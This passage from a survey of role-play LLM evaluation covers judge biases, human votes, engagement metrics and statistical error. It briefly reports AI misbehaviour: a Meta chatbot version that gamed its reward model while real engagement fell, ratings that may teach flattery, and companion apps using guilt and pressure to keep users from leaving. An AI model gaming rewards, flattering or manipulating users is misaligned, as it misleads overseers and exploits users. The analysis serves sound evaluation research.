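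Training was unstable when the team paired only replies next to each other in the ranking, such as second and third. Pairs that included the best or worst reply worked better, as did using every possible pair. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed made training steadier. The team also trained the final version on other role-play data and general preference data.

RoleRM's 88.3% is 17.7 points above the best general reward model, a gap the paper reports as a relative increase of "over 24%". That is a large gain for a small model, but RoleRM had an advantage because part of its training data came from the same four datasets as the test, and its annotators followed similar criteria. The conversations were different, so it can't have memorized the answers, but it may have learned these annotators' preferences or the typical faults of replies that DeepSeek writes as alternatives.

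On CharacterEval, CharacterRM's scores matched human judgments much better than GPT-4's did, but it scored only 61.1% here, well below GPT-4o. CharacterRM was trained on Chinese dialogues with a different set of models, so the change in language or style could explain the drop.

A trained judge may also learn a shortcut. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to distinguish human replies from a model's in conversations with an AI companion. When it was given replies without their context, it learned to reward a human-sounding style. A chatbot trained to score well with it then wrote natural sentences that made no sense in the conversation. They fixed this by including examples in which the user's last message came from a different conversation, so that style alone no longer determined the correct answer.

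### Order

Judges can favour a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. The easiest of these to test is the order of the replies. *RP-Bench*, a community project that also collects human votes, ran 168 comparisons twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge changed its verdict in 64% of them. Choosing at random would have changed the verdict in about 50%, so the judge must often have chosen a reply because of its position.

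This could distort a leaderboard. If the judge picked the first reply in all of those 64% and split the rest evenly between two equally good models, the model whose reply always came first would win 64% + 18% = 82% of the comparisons.

Ding and colleagues used the same remedy as Peng and Chen, running each comparison in both orders and counting a split decision as a tie. If a tie is worth half a win, the model in this example wins 32% + 18% = 50%, which is correct. This always cancels the effect of order, because each reply appears once in each position, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which reply is better. Only about 60 of RP-Bench's 168 comparisons gave a consistent verdict, so a benchmark needs many more comparisons to separate two models. Rating each reply on its own avoids the problem of order, though judges' ratings have other problems.

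### Length

RP-Bench publishes the average length of each model's replies and a judge's rating of whole conversations from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the two is 0.46 across 20 models. This is only suggestive evidence that the judge favors longer replies, because some of the strongest models also write the most. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averages 534 words and comes second. But Mistral's creative-writing model averages 439 words and comes fifteenth, while DeepSeek V3.2 averages 178 words and ties for seventh.

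The project also has a judge start from 100 points and deduct for specific flaws, such as purple prose or repeated descriptions. These scores have almost no correlation with length (−0.12), so asking the judge to find flaws may reduce the reward for length. But some models have only six or eight scored conversations, and such noisy scores would weaken any correlation. Deducting for flaws can also penalize long replies unfairly unless the score corrects for length, as it does in CoSER.

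A length limit like *TRACE BENCH*'s gives the judge less extra length to reward, but it also prevents a model from writing a long reply when the scene needs one. A penalty like *PingPong*'s has to be the right size, and only human ratings can show what size is right. For RoleRM, Ding and colleagues built the correction into the training data by telling annotators to mark down wordy or repetitive replies, typically those over about 80 words.

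### Self-preference

A judge may score its own replies highly because they are good, so a better test of self-preference is whether it scores them higher than other judges do. In the check of *ARCANE*'s judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored its own replies 4.6 points above Qwen3-32B's, while the three other judges scored them 0.5 points above on average. The difference of about 4 points out of 100 could be self-preference. It could also come from different standards for a good reply, since a model presumably writes the kind of reply it would score highly.

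The results of *EvolvingWorld*, which simulates whole fictional worlds, are harder to interpret. Its main judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6. For playing characters, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 95.0 out of 100, Sonnet came second with 89.2, and the best model from another company scored 85.4. For managing the world, Sonnet came last of the nine proprietary models in the main comparison. The benchmark deducts points when invalid output ends a simulation early, and Sonnet's low and very uneven marks for following instructions suggest that this happened often. Its low score for managing the world may reflect those deductions more than how strictly it judged itself, so the score is weak evidence for or against self-preference.

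The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a company with no model in the test, but that is hard when a benchmark covers every major company. The alternative is to average the scores of several judges. In *ARCANE*, averaging all four judges would shrink DeepSeek's lead over Qwen from 4.6 points to 1.6. In *PingPong*, the average of two judges' scores agreed with human ratings better than either judge's scores alone. Averaging reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't correct a preference that all the judges share.

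### What the judge remembers

A judge may rate a famous character by what it learned in training instead of by the profile and the conversation. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other biases, but *PersonaEval* gives two cases that suggest it. In one, a student at Hogwarts recalls what "Mr. Weasley" said at the World Cup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an 85% probability that the speaker was Ron, reasoning that he would naturally quote his father. The speaker is Harry, and Ron would have said "Dad". In the other, a man mentions being a "kingslayer", and QwQ-32B expressed certainty that he was Jaime Lannister, who has that nickname. But the man also mentions his time at Castle Black, where Jaime has never been.

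Both models followed a familiar association and overlooked evidence in the text. The association could have come from the prompt rather than from memory, because the prompt included the candidates' profiles, and Jaime's mentions the nickname. Peng and Chen's experiment with hidden names doesn't settle whether the judge relies on memory, because they restored the names before it saw the replies. A direct test would hide the names from the judge too and check whether its agreement with people changed.

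The best-supported remedy is to give the judge the relevant facts, which improved agreement with people in both *TimeChara* and CharacterBench. This only helps if the judge uses the facts. Gemini still chose Hermione when it was given Harry's thought about Ron.

### Agreement with people

Under favourable conditions, an LLM judge can do nearly as well as a second human rater. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, tested whether characters can interpret what they remember from a long conversation. In one example, a psychological counsellor has to explain why a Ms. Zhang avoids community activities. The conversation mentions her tuberculosis treatment and, separately, that her neighbours have been avoiding her. The best answer is that she stays away because she fears stigma rather than because she is physically unwell.

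GPT-5.1 and two annotators rated the answers to 200 such questions. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.82 and 0.84, and the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. The test conditions favoured the judge because the characters were invented, so it could not rely on training data about them, and because both it and the annotators could see a reference answer. A shared reference answer helps raters agree, but if it is wrong, it can mislead them all in the same way.

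GPT-5.1, the judge, also supplied the rewards for training one version of the team's method, so that version may have learned to produce whatever GPT-5.1 scores highly. But it scored 4.16 out of 5, and a version trained without those rewards scored 4.15. The best outside method scored 4.01, so most of the improvement over it must have another cause.

It may seem odd that judges correlate with people at above 0.8 here when most of them get under 70% of RoleRMBench's pairs right. The two measures are easier to compare after a conversion. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, they put a random pair of replies in the same order with probability

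1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.82 corresponds to agreement on about 81% of pairs, and the annotators' 0.88 to about 84%. *PingPong*'s correlation of 0.46 for staying in character corresponds to 65%, close to GPT-4o's 67% for role consistency on RoleRMBench. These conversions are approximate because real ratings are whole numbers with many ties. They suggest that the older results are consistent with each other, and that a judge is much more reliable when it has a reference answer and a precise question.

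Looser measures of agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Ding and colleagues defend GPT-4o as a judge because, in a side experiment, its ratings were 85% to 90% similar to people's. On their own benchmark, however, it picks the preferred reply 69% of the time. When most ratings fall between 3 and 5, two raters can give similar numbers and still disagree about which reply is better.

### Agreement among judges

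Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3 Pro and report more than 99% agreement. They averaged each judge's scores for a method on each of four qualities, then subtracted the average relative difference between the two judges from 1. This measure is very lenient, since a judge that gave every reply a 4 without reading it would reach 92% to 95% agreement with GPT-5.1, depending on the method. GPT-5.1's averages for this sample of 200 questions also match those for the full test to two decimal places in all 12 cases, which is unlikely to be chance. Both judges put the three methods in the same order on every quality, which is a more useful finding than the agreement percentage.

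Even real agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Suppose two judges each pick the reply that people prefer 70% of the time, roughly the level of the better general judges on RoleRMBench. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. If they instead agree on 90% while each is still wrong on 30%, they must both be wrong on 25% of pairs. The extra agreement comes from shared mistakes. A benchmark that reported only the 90% would make the judges look more accurate than they are.

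LLM judges are likely to share mistakes because they were trained on similar text and, within a benchmark, usually receive the same instructions and character profile. If they all mark Ron's tactful replies as out of character, adding a fourth judge won't correct the error.

The order in which judges agree to rank models can also depend on the wording of the task. In *RP-Bench*, the overall ratings and the flaw-based scores have a rank correlation of only 0.27. Kimi K2.6 ranks seventeenth of 20 by overall rating and second by flaw-based score, though only eight of its conversations were scored for flaws. Several judges could agree perfectly on one order when asked for an overall rating and on a different order when asked to list flaws.

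## What human votes and user behaviour show

LLM judges can share the same mistakes, so benchmark makers also need evidence from people. Some of it comes from votes, in which people choose the better of two replies. The rest comes from records of how people use chat services, such as how long they talk and whether they come back.

### From votes to a ranking

The usual voting procedure comes from the general leaderboard Arena, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A user types a message and two unnamed models reply. The user votes for one or declares a tie, then sees the models' names. Users who can't decide may keep talking, but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns.

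A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which came up earlier with win rates against a baseline, corrects for this. Leaderboards usually write it with a rating, *R*, for each model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A model with rating R has a strength of 10<sup>R/400</sup> in the earlier formula, so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated model. A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

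In *RP-Bench*'s votes on single replies, Gemma 4 26B has the highest rating of the 11 models in the table below, at 1534, and GPT-4.1 has the lowest, at 1472. With a gap of 62 points, Gemma should win 1/(1 + 10<sup>−62/400</sup>) = 1/1.70, or 59%, of their contests, so voters only mildly preferred the highest-rated model to the lowest-rated one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two of the method's conditions: the choice of which models to compare must be unbiased, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. A single rating per model can also hide differences between voters' preferences. Suppose half the voters prefer model A's slow romance to model B's sword fights 90% of the time, and the other half prefer the sword fights just as strongly. A and B get equal ratings, although few voters are indifferent. Such differences are likely in role-play, since Zhu and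 colleagues found that no model was best for all five of their users. They are hard to detect in Arena's data, which don't identify the voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. One person may also have voted many times.

### RP-Bench's two arenas

*RP-Bench* has two sets of human votes. In one, people cast 1,857 votes on single replies, excluding votes the project removed as suspect. In the other, 116 people cast 434 votes on full 12-turn dialogues. The table shows the models rated in both, along with an LLM judge's ratings of whole dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5.

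| Model | Votes on single replies | Votes on full dialogues | Judge's rating | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1534 | 1519 | 4.29 | 350 |
| Mistral Small Creative | 1534 | 1536 | 4.22 | 439 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1529 | 1372 | 4.14 | 141 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1517 | 1487 | 4.19 | 137 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1514 | 1437 | 4.34 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1513 | 1550 | 4.42 | 314 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 1493 | 1411 | 3.98 | 229 |
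| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1492 | 1491 | 4.38 | 178 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1490 | 1508 | 4.37 | 222 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1483 | 1483 | 3.96 | 172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1472 | 1552 | 4.34 | 212 |

The ranking from single replies correlates at −0.14 with the judge's ratings and doesn't correlate positively with any of the project's other LLM judge methods. The ranking from full dialogues, which covers 20 models, correlates at 0.495 with the judge's ratings. The correlation is about 0.60 for the 11 models in the table, so the extra models don't explain the increase.

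According to the project, votes on single replies measure "snap engagement", while votes on full dialogues measure sustained role-play. This explanation is plausible because a vivid opening can win a vote on one reply, but repeated phrases and forgotten facts only show up later.

A much larger general arena offers some support. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes. After they allowed for length and wording, a typical difference in the amount of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to shift an even contest to 52.6% against 47.4%. This link was substantially weaker when users had continued the conversation before voting. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may simply care less about formatting.

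The top four models in *RP-Bench*'s ranking from whole dialogues have no rating for single replies, so the paper goes too far in describing the strongest models as climbing to the top once people saw whole dialogues. Among the 11 models in the table, votes on single replies and votes on whole dialogues have a correlation of −0.13. The negative correlation depends on two models, GPT-4.1, which rose from last to first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from third to last. Without them the correlation is 0.35.

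Length may also explain part of the agreement between the judge and the people who read full dialogues, since both tended to rate models that write more highly. Across the 20 models, the readers' ranking has a correlation of 0.59 with average reply length and 0.495 with the judge's ratings. Holding length constant reduces the correlation between the readers and the judge to about 0.31, though this correction could be too severe, since some of the best models write long replies. The judge's other method, deducting points for flaws, did worse, with a correlation of −0.26 with the readers' votes.

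The two sets of votes differ in more than length. The full dialogues start from 20 prompts meant to provoke failures, and someone who reads a finished dialogue may want different things from someone taking part in one. The voters were self-selected, and the project warns that its findings reflect their tastes. The ratings are also so uncertain that many of the models could be tied. A cleaner experiment would have the same people vote after the first and twelfth replies of a dialogue.

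Even within one dialogue, votes vary widely from turn to turn. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, participants chose between a person's reply and a model's at each of 23 turns. Only 5% preferred the model's reply at turn 12, but 68% did at turn 19. Votes on only a few replies could therefore make the same model look very weak or very strong.

### Conversation length and retention

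Companies can observe what users do without asking them to vote. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this on the chatbot app Chai, using two main measures. *Mean conversation length* is the average number of messages a user sends in a session. *Retention* after 30 days is the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

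The team had a chatbot write four candidate replies for each turn, and a small reward model picked one. They tried three reward models, each trained on past conversations to predict a different aspect of the user's reaction. Each model served a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows how each group differed from users who had no reward model.

| The reward model favoured replies that would | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
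|---|---|---|
| Keep the user talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not make the user ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, though each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two is uncertain. Users presumably ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, and avoiding bad replies seems to have done more to bring people back than prolonging each session.

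*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict among users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Users with longer sessions tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat a long conversation as a sign that the user will return.

Neither measure isolates role-play. Chai's users could switch characters during the experiment, so retention reflects the underlying model in many roles rather than how well it played any one of them. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, although the delay doesn't affect how well the model plays a character. Retention also depends on who the users are. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that some groups of early users stayed far longer than those who came later.

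The Chai paper comes from the company itself, which had an interest in showing that its method keeps users. It reports retention only as a relative change, so +30% could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%. It is also a draft, with placeholders for some of the numbers.

### Meta's figures

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the current one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much people used them, excluding non-users).

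Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, according to an LLM judge. Nie and colleagues conclude that engagement and obedience to the character's description need not conflict, and the results do show that a company can improve both. But they don't show that people used the characters more because they were more faithful. The team worked on both at once, since annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were and also marked and rewrote those that broke character. Most of the fall in violations also came before the launch, while the large engagement tests came after it.

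Some of the gains had other causes. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which also let characters send pictures unprompted and included other improvements, raised it by a further 2.1%.

The twelfth version shows that trained judges can be misleading. On messages from real users, Meta's reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. When users tried it, depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model had been trained on people's preferences on this same service, but the chatbot had become better at getting high scores from it than at satisfying users. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a danger sign.

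Direct feedback from users is also biased. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to be flattering, so a model trained on these ratings may learn to flatter. Meta's report is more candid about failures than one might expect from a company, but it also reports engagement only as relative changes. A seven-day test can't show whether users thought a month later that the time was well spent.

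### Staying without enjoying it

People can stay in a conversation for reasons that have little to do with its quality. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots on six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to discourage the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, had no such replies.

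The researchers then had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. On average, those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Participants who read that the character had grabbed them by the arm sent 1.6 messages.

Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A benchmark that rewarded long conversations would give these manipulative farewells high scores.

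Some of them may also have been good role-play. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character's profile could describe a possessive lover who won't accept a goodbye. In that case, a judge of character consistency should give the reply full marks, though the user may hate it.

### Is engagement the right standard?

Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement and entertainment are the critical qualities to optimize in a social chatbot. On this view, the chatbot is there to give people a conversation they enjoy, so if they like a stern headmaster better when he softens, there is little reason to hold him to his profile. *RMTBench* also puts the user first, but it measures whether users got what they wanted, which could be a short conversation. Character.AI's popularity gives some support to putting the user first. The service attracted millions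 of users even though, in *InCharacter*, its characters matched fans' views of their personalities barely more often than chance.

Song and colleagues take the opposite position, that faithfully sustaining a character is the central ability to test. They argue that users want to be immersed in the company of a living character, which requires the character to behave coherently. This argument also rests partly on a factual claim about what users want. Song and colleagues support it with research on how people become absorbed in stories, but that research does not show that users of these apps prefer faithful characters.

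Users' complaints suggest that coherence matters to at least some of them. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) lists memory and context problems among the main themes in negative reviews of Character.AI's app, along with content filters, charges and login failures. But a study of negative reviews can't measure how much satisfied users care about any of these.

Who wrote the character also matters. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, describes how Replika users customize a single companion after a long survey about what they want. If a user asks for a shy companion and gets a loud one, the model has both broken the profile and ignored the user's wishes. The user can also edit the profile after a change of mind. In a game, the studio controls the villain and may want him to be hateful, even if players, who can't edit him, would spend longer with a charming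 one. A history teacher would have similar reasons to reject an Abraham Lincoln who agrees with every pupil.

Neither Chai nor Meta reports an experiment that changed only how closely the characters kept to their profiles. In such an experiment, half the users would get a more faithful version of the same characters, with replies of the same length and speed. Researchers would also need to ask users whether they had enjoyed the conversation, because the farewell study shows that message counts don't measure enjoyment.

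## What small numbers of characters and dialogues can establish

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions or conversations, and a different sample would give a somewhat different average. Many role-play benchmarks put hundreds of questions to only a handful of characters, which makes their results less certain than a reader would expect from the number of questions.

### The error on one score

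Without extra help, GPT-4o passed 46% of *TimeChara*'s 200 questions about a character's future. Each reply scores 1 or 0, so if the true pass rate is *p*, the variance of one score is p(1 − p). The standard error of an average over *n* independent questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.46 × 0.54/200) = 0.035.

The standard error is 3.5 points, the figure Ahn and colleagues report. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from 39% to 53%.

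A difference between two scores contains the errors of both. Over all 600 questions, GPT-4o scored 64.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 62.7%, each with a standard error of 2.0 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points, so GPT-4o's 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance. Narrative-Experts, a method that works out what a character can know before replying, raised GPT-4o's score by 17.7 points, nearly seven times the standard error of that difference.

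Both models answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test. GPT-4o passed 387 and GPT-4 Turbo 376, and this lead of 11 depends only on the questions where their results differed. The standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of the number of such questions, so the lead would be significant only if there were about 30 or fewer. Since each model failed over a third of the questions, they would have to have failed almost exactly the same ones for the lead to be significant.

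### Questions about the same character

These calculations assume that results on different questions are independent, but a model that knows *Twilight* poorly will tend to fail many questions about Bella Swan. *TimeChara* also draws its 10,895 questions from only 1,643 event summaries, so a model that places one event in the wrong book can fail several questions at once.

Let ρ be the correlation between two scores for the same character, and *m* the number of questions per character. If one score has variance σ², the average for a character has variance

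(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to *m* when ρ is 1, because further questions about a character then add no information to the first.

*TimeChara*'s 200 future questions cover 14 characters, or about 14.3 questions each. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same character, the design effect is 1 + 13.3 × 0.1 = 2.33. This multiplies the standard error by √2.33, raising it from 3.5 points to about 5.4, so the 200 questions give about the same precision as 86 independent ones.

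Adding questions about the same characters would barely reduce the error. Using all 2,923 future questions in the full dataset would reduce it only to 4.3 points, although the formula for independent questions would give 0.9. Spreading the original 200 questions over 100 characters would reduce the error to 3.7 points.

Ahn and colleagues' results for the four book series allow a rough check of the assumed correlation of 0.1. On future questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 19, 27, 23 and 24 out of 50, which is no more variation than independent questions would produce. On questions with false premises, it passed 6 of 25 for *Harry Potter*, 17 for *The Lord of the Rings*, 5 for *Twilight* and 16 for *The Hunger Games*. Judging by the spread of these four results, the average of 44% has a standard error of about 13 points, compared with 5 if the questions were independent. Four series are too few for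 a precise estimate, but clustering evidently matters much more for some kinds of question than for others.

Differences between these four series are a source of error for claims about fiction in general, but not for claims about how GPT-4 Turbo handles these four.

### Which claims survive

Suppose two models are equally good, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any given character. The last column shows how often one of them would still be ahead on every character, or every novel, by luck.

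| Test | Independent units | Lead on all of them by luck |
|---|---|---|
| *TimeChara* | 14 characters | 1 in 8,192 |
| RoleLLM, new characters | 10 characters | 1 in 512 |
| *PingPong* | 8 characters | 1 in 128 |
| RoleLLM, Chinese | 5 characters | 1 in 16 |
| *ARCANE* | 5 novels | 1 in 16 |

With only five characters or dialogues, one model can beat another on all five and the difference will still miss the usual 5% standard for significance. The table overstates how much *TimeChara* can establish, because its 14 characters come from only four series and so may not be independent.

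On TimeChara, the 17.7-point gain from Narrative-Experts is still about three times its standard error after allowing for the clustering of questions by character. With 43 questions per character and the same correlation of 0.1 between questions about one character, the standard error rises from 2.6 to 5.8 points.

PingPong (Gusev) reports 95% margins for its English scores, such as 4.65 ± 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.63 ± 0.06 for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.50 ± 0.09 for GPT-4o in tenth place. The top two are too close to rank. Claude's lead of 0.15 over GPT-4o exceeds their combined margin of 0.11, but the reported margins may be too narrow. The 64 conversations combine eight characters with eight situations, so each conversation shares its character with seven others and its situation with another seven. If sharing either one produces a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by a design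 effect of 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. If the reported margins treat the conversations as independent, correcting them would raise the combined margin from 0.11 to 0.18, and Claude's lead would no longer be clear.

Claude's tendency to refuse is much better established. It refused in 18 of the 64 English conversations, while GPT-4o never did. Each character and each situation appears in only eight conversations, so the refusals must involve at least three characters and three situations.

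RoleLLM gives no error margins for its main scores. In Chinese, RoleGLM averages 45.7 and RoleGPT 45.3, but five characters are too few to rank the models on that difference. Student judges preferred RoleGLM in 52.4% of comparisons. If the 500 Chinese questions they judged were spread evenly over the characters, and judgments about the same character have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 7.4 points, compared with 2.2 if the judgments were independent. With only five characters, a 95% interval also has to extend about 2.8 standard errors each way, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 32% to 73%.

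The result for ten characters outside the training data is more reliable. RoleLLaMA beat Alpaca by 18 points on the score for speaking style. Chance could plausibly explain that gap only if it varied widely between characters, with a standard deviation above 25 points.

In ARCANE, Song and colleagues use paired comparisons and clustered errors. For each of six models, they compared the character arc with five other kinds of context on the same questions, then resampled whole arcs 10,000 times and recalculated the differences. The intervals for all 30 differences exclude zero. The smallest gain from using the arc is 2.2 points (interval 1.4 to 3.0), for Qwen3-8B compared with retrieved passages.

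The redrawing keeps the five novels fixed, though, and treats arcs of the same character as independent, so the intervals are not a good guide to results with other books. The results for individual novels are better evidence that supplying the arc helps across books, at least according to *ARCANE*'s judge and reference answers. The arc was the best of the six contexts in 29 of 30 combinations of model and novel, and in all 12 combinations for the two additional Victorian novels. If the contexts were equally good, it would have come first in about 7 of those 42.

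Small differences between models are harder to establish. With the arc, ARCANE-32B leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error on all 30 published comparisons.

For votes on single replies, *RP-Bench* reports rating intervals about 260 points wide, while the ratings of the 11 models in the earlier table span only 62 points. The intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. Mistral Small Creative received 302 votes, which should be enough to estimate its rating to within about 40 points either way. Its published interval is over three times as wide as that range, presumably because it includes uncertainty about the level of the whole scale, which cancels out when two models are compared.

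Even with the narrower margins, these votes can't show which models are better. By a rough calculation, 11 equally good models with this many votes would spread over about 60 points by luck. The 20 models in the votes on full dialogues span 254 points, but they average only 43 votes each, and the top model, Claude Opus 4.7, has 26. With so few votes, equally good models would spread over about 200 points by luck.

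The project's explanation that the two sets of votes measure different qualities is also uncertain. Their correlation across 11 models is −0.13, but the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The correlation between full-dialogue votes and the LLM judge is 0.495. Its true value is probably not zero, but could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77.

### Six sources of variation

Suppose *PingPong*'s maintainer ran many more dialogues with the same eight characters. This would reduce some kinds of error and leave others almost unchanged.

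| Source | Effect of more dialogues with the same characters | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | None | More characters |
| Situations | Helps only if the situations are new | More situations |
| Randomness in the replies | Reduces it | More dialogues or repeated runs |
| Simulated user | Averages out its randomness but not its habits | Several user models |
| Judge | Averages out its randomness but not its preferences | Several judges |
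| Human annotators | None, unless people rate the new dialogues | More annotators |

Repeated runs are easy to add but often provide little new information. In tests of computer code, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between scores for repeated attempts at the same question. By the design-effect formula, five attempts at one question provide only as much information as 1.04 to 1.5 independent questions. These figures may not apply to role-play, because replies may vary more than code does.

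A judge's ratings can also vary a lot at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in single pointwise ratings was noise between repeated ratings of the same question. Averaging four ratings would reduce that share to about 17%, but it wouldn't remove a judge's consistent preferences. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the variance between different judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge.

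*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can reliably detect, about 1.96√(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of one model's score. Part of that variance comes from judges who favour particular models, and only adding judges reduces that part. If this favouritism has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a five-point scale, a benchmark with one judge can't reliably detect differences below 0.28, however many dialogues it runs. With two judges the limit is 0.20, which is still larger than the 0.15 gap between the highest and lowest of *PingPong*'s top ten English models.

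Gusev's experiment with different judges and simulated users is consistent with this. Switching between the two judges that disagreed most reversed the order of 12 of 28 pairs of models, and switching between the two most different simulated users reversed 8. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* found less sensitivity to the simulated user. Its main effect kept 95% of its size when models from three different families replaced the original user. The two results don't conflict, because an overall trend can easily hold under a change that reorders closely matched models.

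Human ratings have the same problem as LLM ratings. Gusev's five annotators often disagreed, so another five people could have produced noticeably different averages. This makes the judges' correlations with these annotators uncertain, and the number of samples adds to the uncertainty.

### Designing a better test

Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends comparing models question by question. If two scores have standard errors SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> and the models' results have a correlation *r*, the standard error of their difference is

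√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.8 points when the correlation *r* is 0 and 1.5 points when *r* is 0.7. Pairing the scores requires no further testing if the benchmark has kept the individual scores. It removes the effect of a character who is hard for every model, but not the effect of one who suits a particular model. For example, serious Hermione may suit one model and flippant Jack Sparrow another, and averaging out such differences requires more characters.

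The standard errors should then allow for clustering. The simplest method is to calculate each model's lead separately for every character and treat those leads as the data. Another is to redraw whole characters at random, as Song and colleagues did with arcs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions, redrawing each one together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The free software *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and clustering, so a benchmark's makers don't need to write the calculations themselves.

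For a fixed number of dialogues, adding characters is usually better than adding turns or dialogues per character. *PingPong* could keep its 64 conversations but use a different character in each, with eight characters per situation. This would require 56 more character cards and make it impossible to compare situations with the character held constant, but the ranking would depend much less on the choice of characters.

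Adding judges can be worthwhile even if it means using fewer questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined a safety benchmark in which differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using fewer questions and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost, a modest gain equivalent to adding about 20% more independent questions. Designers of a role-play benchmark would need to measure the variation in their own benchmark before deciding how many questions and judges to use.

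Leaderboards also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to this case and tests them on six models that answered 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. A role-play benchmark could use the same methods with characters in place of subjects, and give tied ranks to models whose scores don't differ significantly.
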